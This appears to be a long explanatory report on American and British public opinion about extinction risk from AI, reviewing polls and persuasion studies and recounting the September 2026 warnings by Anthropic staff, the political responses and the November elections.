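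In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said a slowdown would be a good thing and 13% said it would be a bad thing, while the rest were unsure or didn't answer. In the Fox News poll of December 2025, eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach and two in ten preferred to move fast to stay ahead of countries like China. It is easy to agree with being "careful", and respondents didn't have to decide which products to delay.

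Quinnipiac's question about independent safety standards at least mentioned a drawback, and 86% favoured the standards "even if it slows down AI development". Mandatory standards also beat every alternative in a June 2026 poll described in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The institute campaigns for AI regulation, so its choice of questions deserves some scepticism, but pollsters with no such aim have found a similar preference.

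In 2023, support for a pause was 51% in an April poll by Rethink Priorities and between 58% and 61% when YouGov asked its own versions of the question. These wordings differ too much from Public First's to show whether support has fallen since.

Public opinion of AI may be harsher in Britain. In a January 2025 YouGov poll of British adults, 60% favoured outlawing AI smarter than humans. The poll was conducted for ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and the question's wording may have encouraged that answer.

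### Whom people trust

Most Americans do not trust the executives who give many of the warnings. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 45% said they had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% said they had little, and only 3% said they had a lot. In the British poll for ControlAI, 9% trusted technology executives to act in the public interest when discussing regulation.

Many people who distrust AI executives still worry about the danger, though someone who believes the hype objection might expect them to dismiss it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% of respondents were concerned about human survival and 74% had little or no trust in AI leaders, so at least 47% must have been in both groups. The poll doesn't show why. They may have listened to other people, such as Geoffrey Hinton, or they may distrust the companies because they think the companies are building something dangerous.

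People also suspect the companies' motives. In May 2026, 78% of respondents told CBS News (2026) that AI companies were encouraging AI's use to give themselves more power, and 78% said the companies wanted to replace human workers. But 71% thought the companies were trying to advance science and medicine, so at least 49% thought they wanted both more power and progress in science and medicine.

Politicians have not gained much from this distrust. In October two-thirds of Americans, including 54% of Republicans, said the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI. Asked which party they trusted to handle it, 26% chose the Democrats, 19% the Republicans and 49% neither.

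## What changes people's minds when they hear the argument?

Hearing the case for extinction risk could change how likely a listener thinks extinction is (belief), how much it worries them (concern), how much attention they want it to get compared with other problems (priority), and what they do about it, such as signing a petition (action).

How likely people think extinction is and how much priority they give it don't always change together. In Jain's poll, voters who thought extinction likely were hardly more inclined than others to make AI a top issue. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* reports the reverse pattern in five studies of 2,147 people in the United States and China. The median American put the chance of human extinction this century at only 5%, yet participants thought that preventing it deserved far more of society's resources.

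### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a public lecture at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, one of its two authors, spoke for 13 minutes on why superintelligence could kill everyone. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the idea that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

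Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event, and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. They matched the answers of 89 people who completed both surveys. The main question was how likely extinction or similarly severe disempowerment would be if AI companies went ahead largely unimpeded.

| What the 89 people answered | Before | After |
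|---|---|---|
| Average estimate of the risk | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Average confidence in that estimate, from 1 to 5 | 2.72 | 3.02 |
| Very or completely confident | 17% | 28% |
| Agree that reducing the risk should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agree | 73% | 85% |

The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, which makes the change look bigger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and those two figures are the midpoints of neighbouring ranges, so the median couldn't have risen by less. Most people (54 of 89) gave the same answer both times, while 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

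People new to the subject raised their estimates most. Of the 15 who had known a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, for an average rise of 12 points. The average rise was 10 points among those with moderate knowledge and 3 among those who had heard a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. Two people are too few to show that experts find the argument unconvincing. The groups had started with similar estimates, and people who already know an argument have less to learn from hearing it again.

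The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, so it was not typical. There was also no control group, so some of the six-point rise may have come from answering the same questions twice, or from wanting to please a speaker who had just argued for a high number. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If unconvinced people were more likely to skip the second, the matched results overstate the effect. Kestin and Soares asked about prior familiarity only after the talk, which could have impressed people enough to make them feel they had known less.

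The study also had no follow-up, so nobody knows how long the higher estimates lasted. It is reasonable evidence that an hour of argument can raise interested newcomers' estimates for a short time. It can't show how the general public would respond.

### One article or one video

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to raise public awareness of such dangers, recruited more typical audiences through a paid survey website. In Georgiadis's *Paper summary the effectiveness of AI existential risk*, 500 American and Dutch adults each saw one news article or video. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. The effect of videos was 4.8 points larger than that of articles, and women changed their views more than men did.

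Participants also listed the three events they thought most likely to cause extinction. After watching a video about AI, 40% named AI for the first time or ranked it higher. The question is partly a test of memory, since AI comes to mind easily just after such a video.

The study again had no control group or follow-up. Georgiadis, citing earlier research, wrote that about half of such effects tend to last. The Existential Risk Observatory had previously used the same proportion for readers who change their minds after a newspaper opinion article. That is a reasonable guess for articles about AI, but it wasn't measured on them.

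In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans, 50 for each item, and added a question about concern.

| Item | Rise in average estimate of extinction risk | Rise in concern, on a scale of 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Time, article by Eliezer Yudkowsky | 11 points | 1.3 |
| CNN, interview with Stuart Russell | 9 points | 1.5 |
| CNBC, interview with Gary Marcus | 9 points | 1.3 |
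| The Economist | about 8 points | 1.5 |
| Fox News, video | about 8 points | 0.7 |
| Time, article by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy | about 4 points | 1.3 |
| Fox News, article | about 4 points | 0.9 |

The Observatory concluded that trusted outlets persuade people more. Over 80% of participants had some trust in Time, CNN, CNBC and The Economist, compared with 55% to 62% for Fox News. This difference in trust fits the figures for concern, but it can't explain why one article in Time raised estimates by 11 points and another by 4. Researchers would have to show the same words under different names to isolate the messenger's effect.

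The differences may also be partly chance. If the change in a person's answer typically differs from the average change by 20 points (an assumed figure), a gap of at least 7 points between two groups of 50 would appear by chance about one time in twelve.

The Fox News video raised belief in extinction risk from AI as much as The Economist's piece did, but it raised concern only half as much. Yudkowsky's article, which called for shutting down AI development, raised belief the most. It is one of the bluntest pieces published on the subject, but its bluntness didn't stop people from accepting the argument, at least in the short term.

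### Does the way of telling it matter?

In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, Tabi Ward and colleagues wrote short stories about AI risks such as deepfakes, biased facial recognition and chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about a single victim and one that gave statistics. They showed one story to each of 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia.

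Concern rose whichever version people read. It ended up 0.06 points higher among those who read about a single victim, apparently because they found the story more vivid. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is too small to matter much. The most compelling story, about the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, was also the only one set in the future. So people can find a danger compelling before it has happened, though one poisoned person is much easier to picture than human extinction.

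Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* reports a smaller test in which 100 people saw a three-minute explanation of catastrophic risks from AI and were asked directly how their views had changed. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. People who have just read a warning can easily guess which answer its writer hopes for, and asking them how much they have changed makes guessing even easier.

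*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) describes an experiment with a gentler prompt, in which some officials first had to think about children born in their community today. All the officials, prompted or not, then judged whether AI's effect on the United States between now and 2100 would be positive or negative. The prompt made no statistically significant difference. It contained no argument, so the result suggests only that reminding people of the long term isn't enough to change their view of AI.

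The studies by the Observatory, Wilson, and Kestin and Soares all lack a control group, but Hoes and Gilardi had one and still found a small rise in how capable people thought AI was of causing an existential catastrophe. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly well supported, but its usual size and how long it lasts are not well established.

### From worry to a petition

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue that extinction messages have not produced lasting mobilisation and probably never will. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They want strong AI rules, including protection against catastrophe, and advise campaigners to seek them by talking about jobs and children.

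A survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 tested 18 messages, three each about children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages, and people picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by contacting their representative. Messages about jobs ranked first, those about children were also near the top, and those about existential risk ranked last.

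This method ranks messages well because it forces people to choose. But some message has to come last even if all 18 would move people, and the test had no control group that saw no message. Trippenbach and colleagues also overstate their result when they call existential risk the worst theme in every demographic group. In their own breakdown, it ranks fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24 and second worst in some other groups.

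People were also predicting their own behaviour. Focus group participants cared a lot about jobs, but they rarely connected the danger to politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. So a message about jobs could score highest in the test and still lead few people to write to Congress.

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a larger trial in March 2026. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder, reports that the lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. Environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14.

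These scores seem to be relative to the winner, so 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people would act. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence than a stated intention. But the essay gives that figure for everyone together, so it doesn't show whether people who read about extinction were more likely to sign than people who read about something else.

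| Who took part | Comparison | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard audience, 89 people | Their own earlier answers | Belief, priority |
| American and Dutch adults, 500 | Their own earlier answers | Belief |
| American adults, 350 | Their own earlier answers | Belief, concern |
| Wilson's pilot, 100 people | Their memory of their earlier view | Concern, support for regulation |
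| Ward's readers, 1,794 | A different version of the story | Concern |
| Local US officials | No prompt | Belief about AI's overall effect |
| Hoes and Gilardi's participants, 10,800 | No headlines, or other headlines | Belief |
| Trippenbach's respondents, 1,063 | Other messages | Stated likelihood of acting |
| Social Change Lab's participants, 3,467 | Other harms | Willingness to act, signing a petition |

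The studies that favour extinction messages mostly measured belief and concern, while the two that count against them measured action. Both sets of results could be correct, because a person may leave a lecture convinced that AI could kill everyone and still see nothing useful to do about it. Someone who hears that a nearby data centre will raise their electricity bill can go to the next planning meeting.

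Small trials may not predict what happens outside them, either. *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the lab's funding request on Manifund, lists this among the ways the project could fail.

### Have the warnings failed to mobilise people?

Trippenbach and colleagues base their historical claim largely on Google search data. Searches for "AI extinction" jumped when the one-sentence statement came out in May 2023, but stayed very low overall. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported that a 16-year-old, Adam Raine, had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. The researchers admit that search figures are volatile and suggest looking at donations and membership instead.

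Another explanation for the lack of a mass movement is that the 2023 statement proposed no law or other measure, so even readers who fully agreed with it had nothing specific to demand. A later appeal for a ban on superintelligence was open to the public, and over 130,000 people signed it.

The technology founder compares PauseAI's largest protest, which drew about 300 people in London in February 2026, with a petition in a small Pennsylvania town that collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. But signing a petition takes much less effort than travelling to a march.

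The figures on concern also conflict. The founder reports that the Seismic Foundation found worry about losing control of AI had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for the foundation, cite the same research but say this worry has held steady at around 60%. The questions were probably different, and until someone explains the discrepancy, neither figure is good evidence that the warnings backfired.

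Unprompted awareness of extinction risk from AI has clearly grown. In Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, the share of Americans who named AI among the three most likely causes of extinction rose from 7% in December 2022 to 24% in December 2025 and 34% after the summer of 2026. With 300 people in the survey, the last rise probably isn't due to chance. But we can't tell how much the warnings contributed to it, because the Hugging Face breach was also in the news.

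### Three proposed barriers

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why extinction messages might fail. They acknowledge that nobody has tested these directly on AI, so each depends on research about other topics.

One possible explanation for why people reject the warning is that they avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, a reminder of death makes people cling to their existing beliefs and values. In an experiment published in 1989, judges who had been thinking about their own death set bail for a woman accused of prostitution at an average of $455, compared with $50 for other judges. But the experiment tested how people treat someone who breaks a rule, not whether they reject a warning.

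The theory is also in some doubt. In a study published in 2022 by Richard Klein and colleagues, 21 laboratories tried to repeat another well-known experiment on reminders of death and found no clear effect, though supporters of the theory dispute the methods. The Observatory's results are more relevant to AI, and they show that people who read that everyone might die became more worried. Those people might still avoid the subject the following week, which would fit the theory, but nobody has checked.

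The second barrier is that people underestimate exponential growth. Suppose an AI system can do tasks that take a person an hour, and the length of task it can do doubles every four months. After two years, it will be able to do tasks that take a person 64 hours. Someone who sees the length grow by one hour in the first four months, and assumes it will keep growing by the same amount, will expect seven hours.

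The evidence for this bias is strong, even among educated people, which is a good reason to expect readers to find the speed of AI 2027 unrealistic. It is less clear that correcting the bias would make them act. Joris Lammers and colleagues tested this for the coronavirus in 2020 and found that people who understood the growth better were more supportive of social distancing. A similar experiment on AI would be easy to run. Correcting the bias would not help with people who understand exponential growth but expect it to stop.

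The third barrier is that extinction by AI has no connection to anyone's own life. Trippenbach and colleagues rely here on the self-reference effect, the well-established finding that people remember information better when they relate it to themselves. That finding is about memory, and it doesn't show that people ignore information they can't relate to themselves. The idea is still plausible. It fits the popularity of messages about jobs and children, and the small advantage Ward found for stories about one victim, although the most compelling of those stories was imaginary.

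The 1983 television film *The Day After* is a difficult case because it affected public opinion about nuclear war, which nobody had experienced. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that people remembered Hiroshima and the bombed cities of Europe and Asia. But the film was American, and most of its viewers had never lived in a bombed city. They had seen pictures of one, and pictures may be enough to affect opinion even though they are much less than personal experience.

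*The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economics paper, describes another possible obstacle. In its model, people who accept that humanity may end become more impatient, because it makes sense to enjoy things before the disaster. If you think there is a 2% chance each year that everyone dies, a benefit 50 years away is worth only about 36% as much to you as it would be if you were sure people would be around to enjoy it. Preventing extinction costs money now and brings most of its benefits later, so taking the danger seriously could make you less willing to pay for prevention. This result comes from a model rather than from observing real people, and Wilson's participants reported the opposite effect on their support for regulation.

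### Say it bluntly, or start somewhere else?

Soares thinks campaigners should say exactly what they believe. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, written before his book came out, he argues that listeners notice when a speaker is embarrassed and treat the idea as embarrassing too. He describes a dinner where other guests cautiously suggested to an elected official that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that he was more worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years.

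Soares's main example of softening the argument is SB-1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Soares had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. One of them, a friend of his, concluded from the veto that the bill had already been slightly too controversial. Soares concluded instead that politicians had taken it for an ordinary attempt to regulate an industry, because annual reports seemed too mild a demand from people who thought everyone might die. He thinks listeners find such a mismatch "fishy". He accepts that the veto fits either explanation.

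He offers the reception of his book as better evidence. He and Yudkowsky asked seven national security professionals for an endorsement. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But few of the celebrities they emailed replied, and most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment. The members of Congress who praised the book privately would not do so in public. This shows that some influential people will listen to a blunt argument, but it shows very little about how the average voter would react.

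In the essay, the technology founder wants the public to hear about concrete harms first, but credits ControlAI's three-person team with persuading more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures by talking about extinction. Legislators have staff and can quickly propose a law, while most voters can't, so the best message for legislators may be a poor one for voters.

Soares's objection is about more than effectiveness. If campaigners recruit parents by talking about chatbots when their real worry is extinction, the parents may feel used once they find out. They may also be satisfied before anything is done about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about present harms will lead to safety testing, outside audits and legal liability, which would also help prevent catastrophe, but they admit that governments might stop at age limits for chatbots. People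 who think only a ban on superintelligence would be enough have little reason to expect one from a campaign about teenagers' screen time.

Campaigners can start with jobs or children without hiding anything, provided they go on to say what else worries them. The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* similarly advises people to begin with values they share with the listener, then to speak plainly and personally about the danger and keep the conversation constructive. Soares would probably accept the plain speaking, but in a discussion of *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger*, he objects to telling people to pay attention "even if" the chance is really small, because hardly anyone who has studied the subject thinks it is small.

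Some supporters also dislike treating fear as a sign of success. One reader of Georgiadis's results, who was planning a similar project, didn't want to judge it by how many people "now have a new nightmare", and another suggested instead asking people whether they would fund safety research. A defender of the study replied that learning about the danger had caused him stress at times, but he had never regretted it. He added that he knew nobody who wished they had heard about climate change later.

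## Why did the warnings of September 2026 spread, and what followed?

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after four months there. He had studied mathematics at Cambridge and spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from enormous amounts of text. He announced his resignation in a thread on X, and International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes much of it.

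Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...". He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped how much was at stake. In his view, Anthropic's staff had, but they believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they felt they had to build such AI first.

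Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right. He wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He said that current models pose no such threat, and that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that extinction could come within a few years and that senior employees tended to be the most worried, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. Marks said he was writing in a personal capacity, according to LBC's *They're gambling with our lives* (2026).

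### Amodei's essay and the replies

On Saturday 12 September Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". His reasons for alarm were the Hugging Face breach in July and early signs that AI was helping to build its successors. He wanted companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could catch up, but did not want them to stop.

Amodei's plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access to their models as employees have, the leading developers would coordinate their pace, and governments would seek international cooperation. He wanted an antitrust waiver for the second step because antitrust law can block agreements between competitors.

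Sam Altman agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators too. On Sunday he added that OpenAI could start without waiting for a waiver or a new law, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported deliberate pacing but warned against letting a handful of companies control AI. Mark Zuckerberg opposed an industry-wide slowdown, saying Meta had delayed its own Muse agent over safety concerns without asking rivals to do the same, according to The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*.

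On 14 September, Donald Trump responded to the warnings in a phone call to Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. Huang held a microphone to the phone, and Trump told an audience of hundreds that robots would not take over the world and that slowing down would help China. Huang told him he was right, according to Tiền Phong's *CEO Nvidia bật loa ngoài cho hàng trăm người nghe cuộc gọi*. Huang also praised Coxon's courage, but distinguished between reporting a problem inside a company and predicting the future.

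A few days later Huang told CBS News that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030. This contradicts Coxon's deadline but not Hubinger's estimate, which runs to 2036. Huang also said the companies asking for a slowdown wanted relief from existing laws, according to Financial Express' *Scaring people is unnecessary*. He was partly right, because Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver, but Anthropic had also proposed new legal duties for itself and its rivals in June.

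### How far the post travelled

Coxon's post had over 100 million views within days, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million. Mrinank Sharma's post on leaving Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, which warned that "the world is in peril", had about 1 million in its first 48 hours.

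X counts a view each time a post appears on a logged-in user's screen, so the same person can be counted more than once. If people who saw Coxon's post saw it four times on average, 100 million views would mean 25 million people. Lichtenberg later writes of "over 100 million accounts", which is a much larger claim. A view also doesn't show that someone read the post or agreed with it, and people who share a post to mock it add to the total.

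The figures for the three resignations don't cover equal periods, and X may have changed how it promotes posts between 2024 and 2026. But a figure 16 times Leike's and about 100 times Sharma's is too large for these problems to fully explain.

### Why this warning and not the others?

Leike had been far more senior than Coxon, so rank can't explain the difference. Hubinger's reply is a more likely explanation. Companies usually dispute what former employees say about them, but Hubinger, a senior employee still at Anthropic, publicly agreed. Axios thought this made the warning vastly more explosive. Hourly view counts would show whether the post began to spread widely before or after he replied.

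The July incidents may also explain why the warnings spread. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) argues that the Hugging Face breach gave people a tangible example of AI going wrong. Leike and Sharma had no comparable example to point to.

Lichtenberg puts more weight on anger over data centres. Opposition to them became a majority view in February and March 2026, around the time Sharma resigned. Local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter. Over the summer, the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, who had welcomed the industry, moved to restrict it. Higher electricity bills may make people more willing to listen to accusations against AI companies, though they are no reason to believe that AI will cause extinction.

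The employees' letter of July 2026 helps test all three explanations, because senior insiders signed it, it came out a week after OpenAI disclosed the breach, and data centres were already unpopular. It made news but drew a much smaller reaction than Coxon did, probably partly because its signatories asked for "technical and governance tools", while Coxon said that AI could kill everyone. Lichtenberg calls Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's, but the line he quotes is about safety losing out to "shiny products". Readers who had never heard of alignment could miss the danger in Leike's complaint, but not in Coxon's.

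Luck may also have mattered a great deal. In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published an experiment in which more than 14,000 people could listen to songs by unknown bands and download them. The researchers put some participants into eight separate groups, where they could see how often others in their group had downloaded each song. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but a song in between could easily be a hit in one group and fail in another. If September 2026 had happened eight times, Coxon's post might have gone unnoticed in several of them. With so few warnings to compare, nobody can say how much each cause contributed.

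### What a cascade does and doesn't show

People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. In 1999 the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how this habit can produce what they called an availability cascade. Someone voices a fear and others repeat it, which makes the danger easier to imagine and therefore more believable, so more people repeat it. Some people join in because they take other people's alarm as evidence that the danger is real, and others because they don't want to seem careless.

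A simple game shows how the copying works. A bag holds red and blue balls, and one colour, though players don't know which, makes up two-thirds of them. People take turns to draw a ball in private, put it back and announce which colour they think is more common. Suppose the first two people draw red and say red. A third person who draws blue should still say red, because two draws outweigh one. Everyone after that is in the same position, so a hundred people may end up saying red.

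The chance that the group is wrong is one in five, the same as after the first two draws. If all hundred had announced the ball they drew, the majority would almost certainly have been right. The later answers add no evidence, though they seem to, because each person is only repeating what they heard. The group is still usually right. But a cascade can spread a false warning as easily as a true one, so you can't judge whether a warning is true by how many people repeat it.

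By this reasoning, Coxon's post reaching a hundred million views added nothing to the case for extinction risk. The replies from Hubinger and Marks added something, because both knew first-hand what their colleagues thought, but the replies mainly confirmed that people at Anthropic believe AI could kill everyone. Whether it could is a separate question, and the colleagues' opinions on it are not independent, because they read the same papers and talk to each other every day.

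A cascade can also make agreement look wider than it is. In two polling series that used the same questions before and after the September warnings, people's general view of AI changed little.

### Alarm, scorn and "then stop"

The warnings reached people who don't normally follow AI. The country singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously. An arts reporter in Forlini's group chat asked her for "thoughts on the impending AI apocalypse and what to do about it".

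Many people called Hubinger's reply either a disastrous gaffe or deliberate fear marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from selling its shares to the public. Trump called the fear that AI could take over the world a "hoax". Coxon's finances don't support the marketing theory. Some reports suggested that he had given up shares, but according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he told Axios that employees had to stay six months before receiving any. He left two months before that point, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation.

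A common response was anger that people who feared the technology were still building it. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told Anthropic and OpenAI that if they didn't want superintelligence to exist, they could simply agree not to build it. According to Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*, he thought they should slow down if their unreleased models really were dangerous, but without asking for special treatment. This is a fair challenge to the two leading companies, but a weaker argument against the warning, because Meta or a Chinese developer could carry on if they stopped.

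Forlini mainly complained that Coxon gave the public nothing to do. Coxon didn't name a law to pass or a project to cancel, and he addressed his appeal to other researchers. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting" and wanted proof of specific negligence. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon wasn't a whistleblower, because he revealed no private information about either company.

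Krietzberg's description is accurate. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but was worried about what Anthropic would do under more pressure. When he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, he meant that joining the race was itself irresponsible. The complaint that he proposed nothing is fairer to his thread, which far more people saw, than to his interviews, in which he called for coordination between companies and suggested a temporary ban on making models more capable.

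There is little sign that frightened people stopped using AI products. Anthropic's revenue kept growing in the quarter that ended three weeks after Coxon's post. That is weak evidence, because most of the quarter came before the post and businesses can't replace their software in three weeks.

### The attack on Altman's home

In April 2026, five months before Coxon's post, someone attacked Sam Altman's home. The attack prompted a dispute about whether talk of extinction encourages violence.

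Someone who believes that a few executives are about to kill everyone might decide that attacking them is self-defence. Critics often cite Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 line in Time that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He has said he was describing how states might enforce a treaty, and that individuals should not resort to violence. Campaigners also argue that violence would discredit them without stopping development, since other people would continue the work.

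We can't tell from one attack how often warnings lead to violence. Any message that reaches tens of millions of people will reach a few who are already inclined to violence. The possibility of violence doesn't affect whether a warning is true, but it is a good reason for the people giving warnings to choose their words carefully and to suggest something lawful that a frightened person can do. Forlini found no such suggestion in Coxon's thread.

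### A bill, a briefing and an accord

Politicians reacted to Coxon faster than they had to earlier resignations. Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders arranged for senators to attend a briefing the following week on AI's "extraordinary dangers".

On 23 September Sanders and Greg Casar unveiled their bill to ban superintelligence. The ban would cover any system that exceeds human cognitive ability, and any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Developers of other advanced AI would have to pause until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and would then need its approval before releasing a model. Some offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

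Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people shouldn't play such games. But Republicans controlled Congress, and the bill was still in committee in early November, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

On 29 September Trump signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*). The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce the accord in court. Companies had to accept little about extinction risk to join. Nvidia signed even though its chief executive, Huang, had put the chance of the world ending in 2030 at zero.

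It would be easy to give Coxon credit for all of this. Much of it had started before he resigned.

| Development | Before 8 September | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Outside checks on developers | In June, Anthropic proposed a law requiring independent evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators the same access as employees |
| Slower training | In August, OpenAI paused some training for about two weeks | Amodei and Altman publicly backed a slower pace |
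| Federal law | Sanders and others had proposed a moratorium on new data centres | Sanders and Casar introduced a ban on superintelligence |
| Local restrictions | Most people already opposed a data centre near them | Dozens of communities voted for limits in November |

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* contains the June proposal and mentions that California and New York already required developers to publish test results. Altman said OpenAI had been discussing the pace of development for weeks before Amodei's essay. The July incidents and the employees' letter are enough to explain those discussions. Coxon's post more plausibly affected the timing and the language of the warnings. Amodei published his essay four days after the post, and politicians who had talked about jobs and electricity bills began to talk about extinction as well.

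### The November elections

Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November. Opposition to data centres helped shape several important races, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reported that in Texas and Ohio, where companies are building many data centres, Gina Hinojosa and Sherrod Brown used voters' unease about the centres to help defeat Republican incumbents.

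Two groups funded largely by people in technology spent heavily on opposite sides of the midterm fight over AI regulation. Public First, which is unrelated to the London polling firm of the same name, supports stricter regulation and receives money from Anthropic. It spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates for Congress won. Leading the Future, whose backers include Marc Andreessen, wants light regulation. It spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races still undecided when NDTV Profit published *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

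Those win rates reflect how each group chose its candidates more than what voters wanted. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats with little record on AI. It also helped defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, in a June primary, well before Coxon was known outside the industry. Some of its winners may disappoint it. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the candidates it helped most, said that AI "could also destroy our kids" and called for federal guardrails.

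According to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #85*, 56% of voters in one poll said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but more said the same about government corruption and the cost of living. Hiscott and Hendrycks consider it unclear how much AI affected the election results, even though they write for the Center for AI Safety, which would have reason to claim a victory.

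Extinction came up in the campaign mostly as a criticism of the rich. Jon Ossoff, who won re-election to the Senate in Georgia, said that "tech titans build bunkers" while they warn that their own AI could wipe people out. Voters could agree with that criticism without believing that AI will kill anyone.

The clearest legal changes were local. NDTV Profit counted 43 cities that voted to restrict data centres, while Sanders later said voters in 46 of 47 communities had done so. These votes could slow AI development a little by making it harder to add computing power, but most opponents worried about electricity and water.

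### Where things stood in early December

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. It would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model in research on its successors, according to *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026). This commitment is more specific than anything in his September essay. The same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people".

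The next day Jeff Bezos unveiled Ergo, a large Amazon model that anyone can download, modify and run. Ergo may be well behind the models Amodei is worried about, but Amazon had not joined the call for a slower pace, and no law required it to slow down.

Congress had not passed the ban or the pause by 2 December. That day, Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency". He cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance of extinction and said, "I would be rather safe than sorry", according to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*. TechRadar reported in *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* that he plans to revive the bill when the new Congress meets in January. Democrats will then control both chambers, but the bill would normally need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump could veto it.
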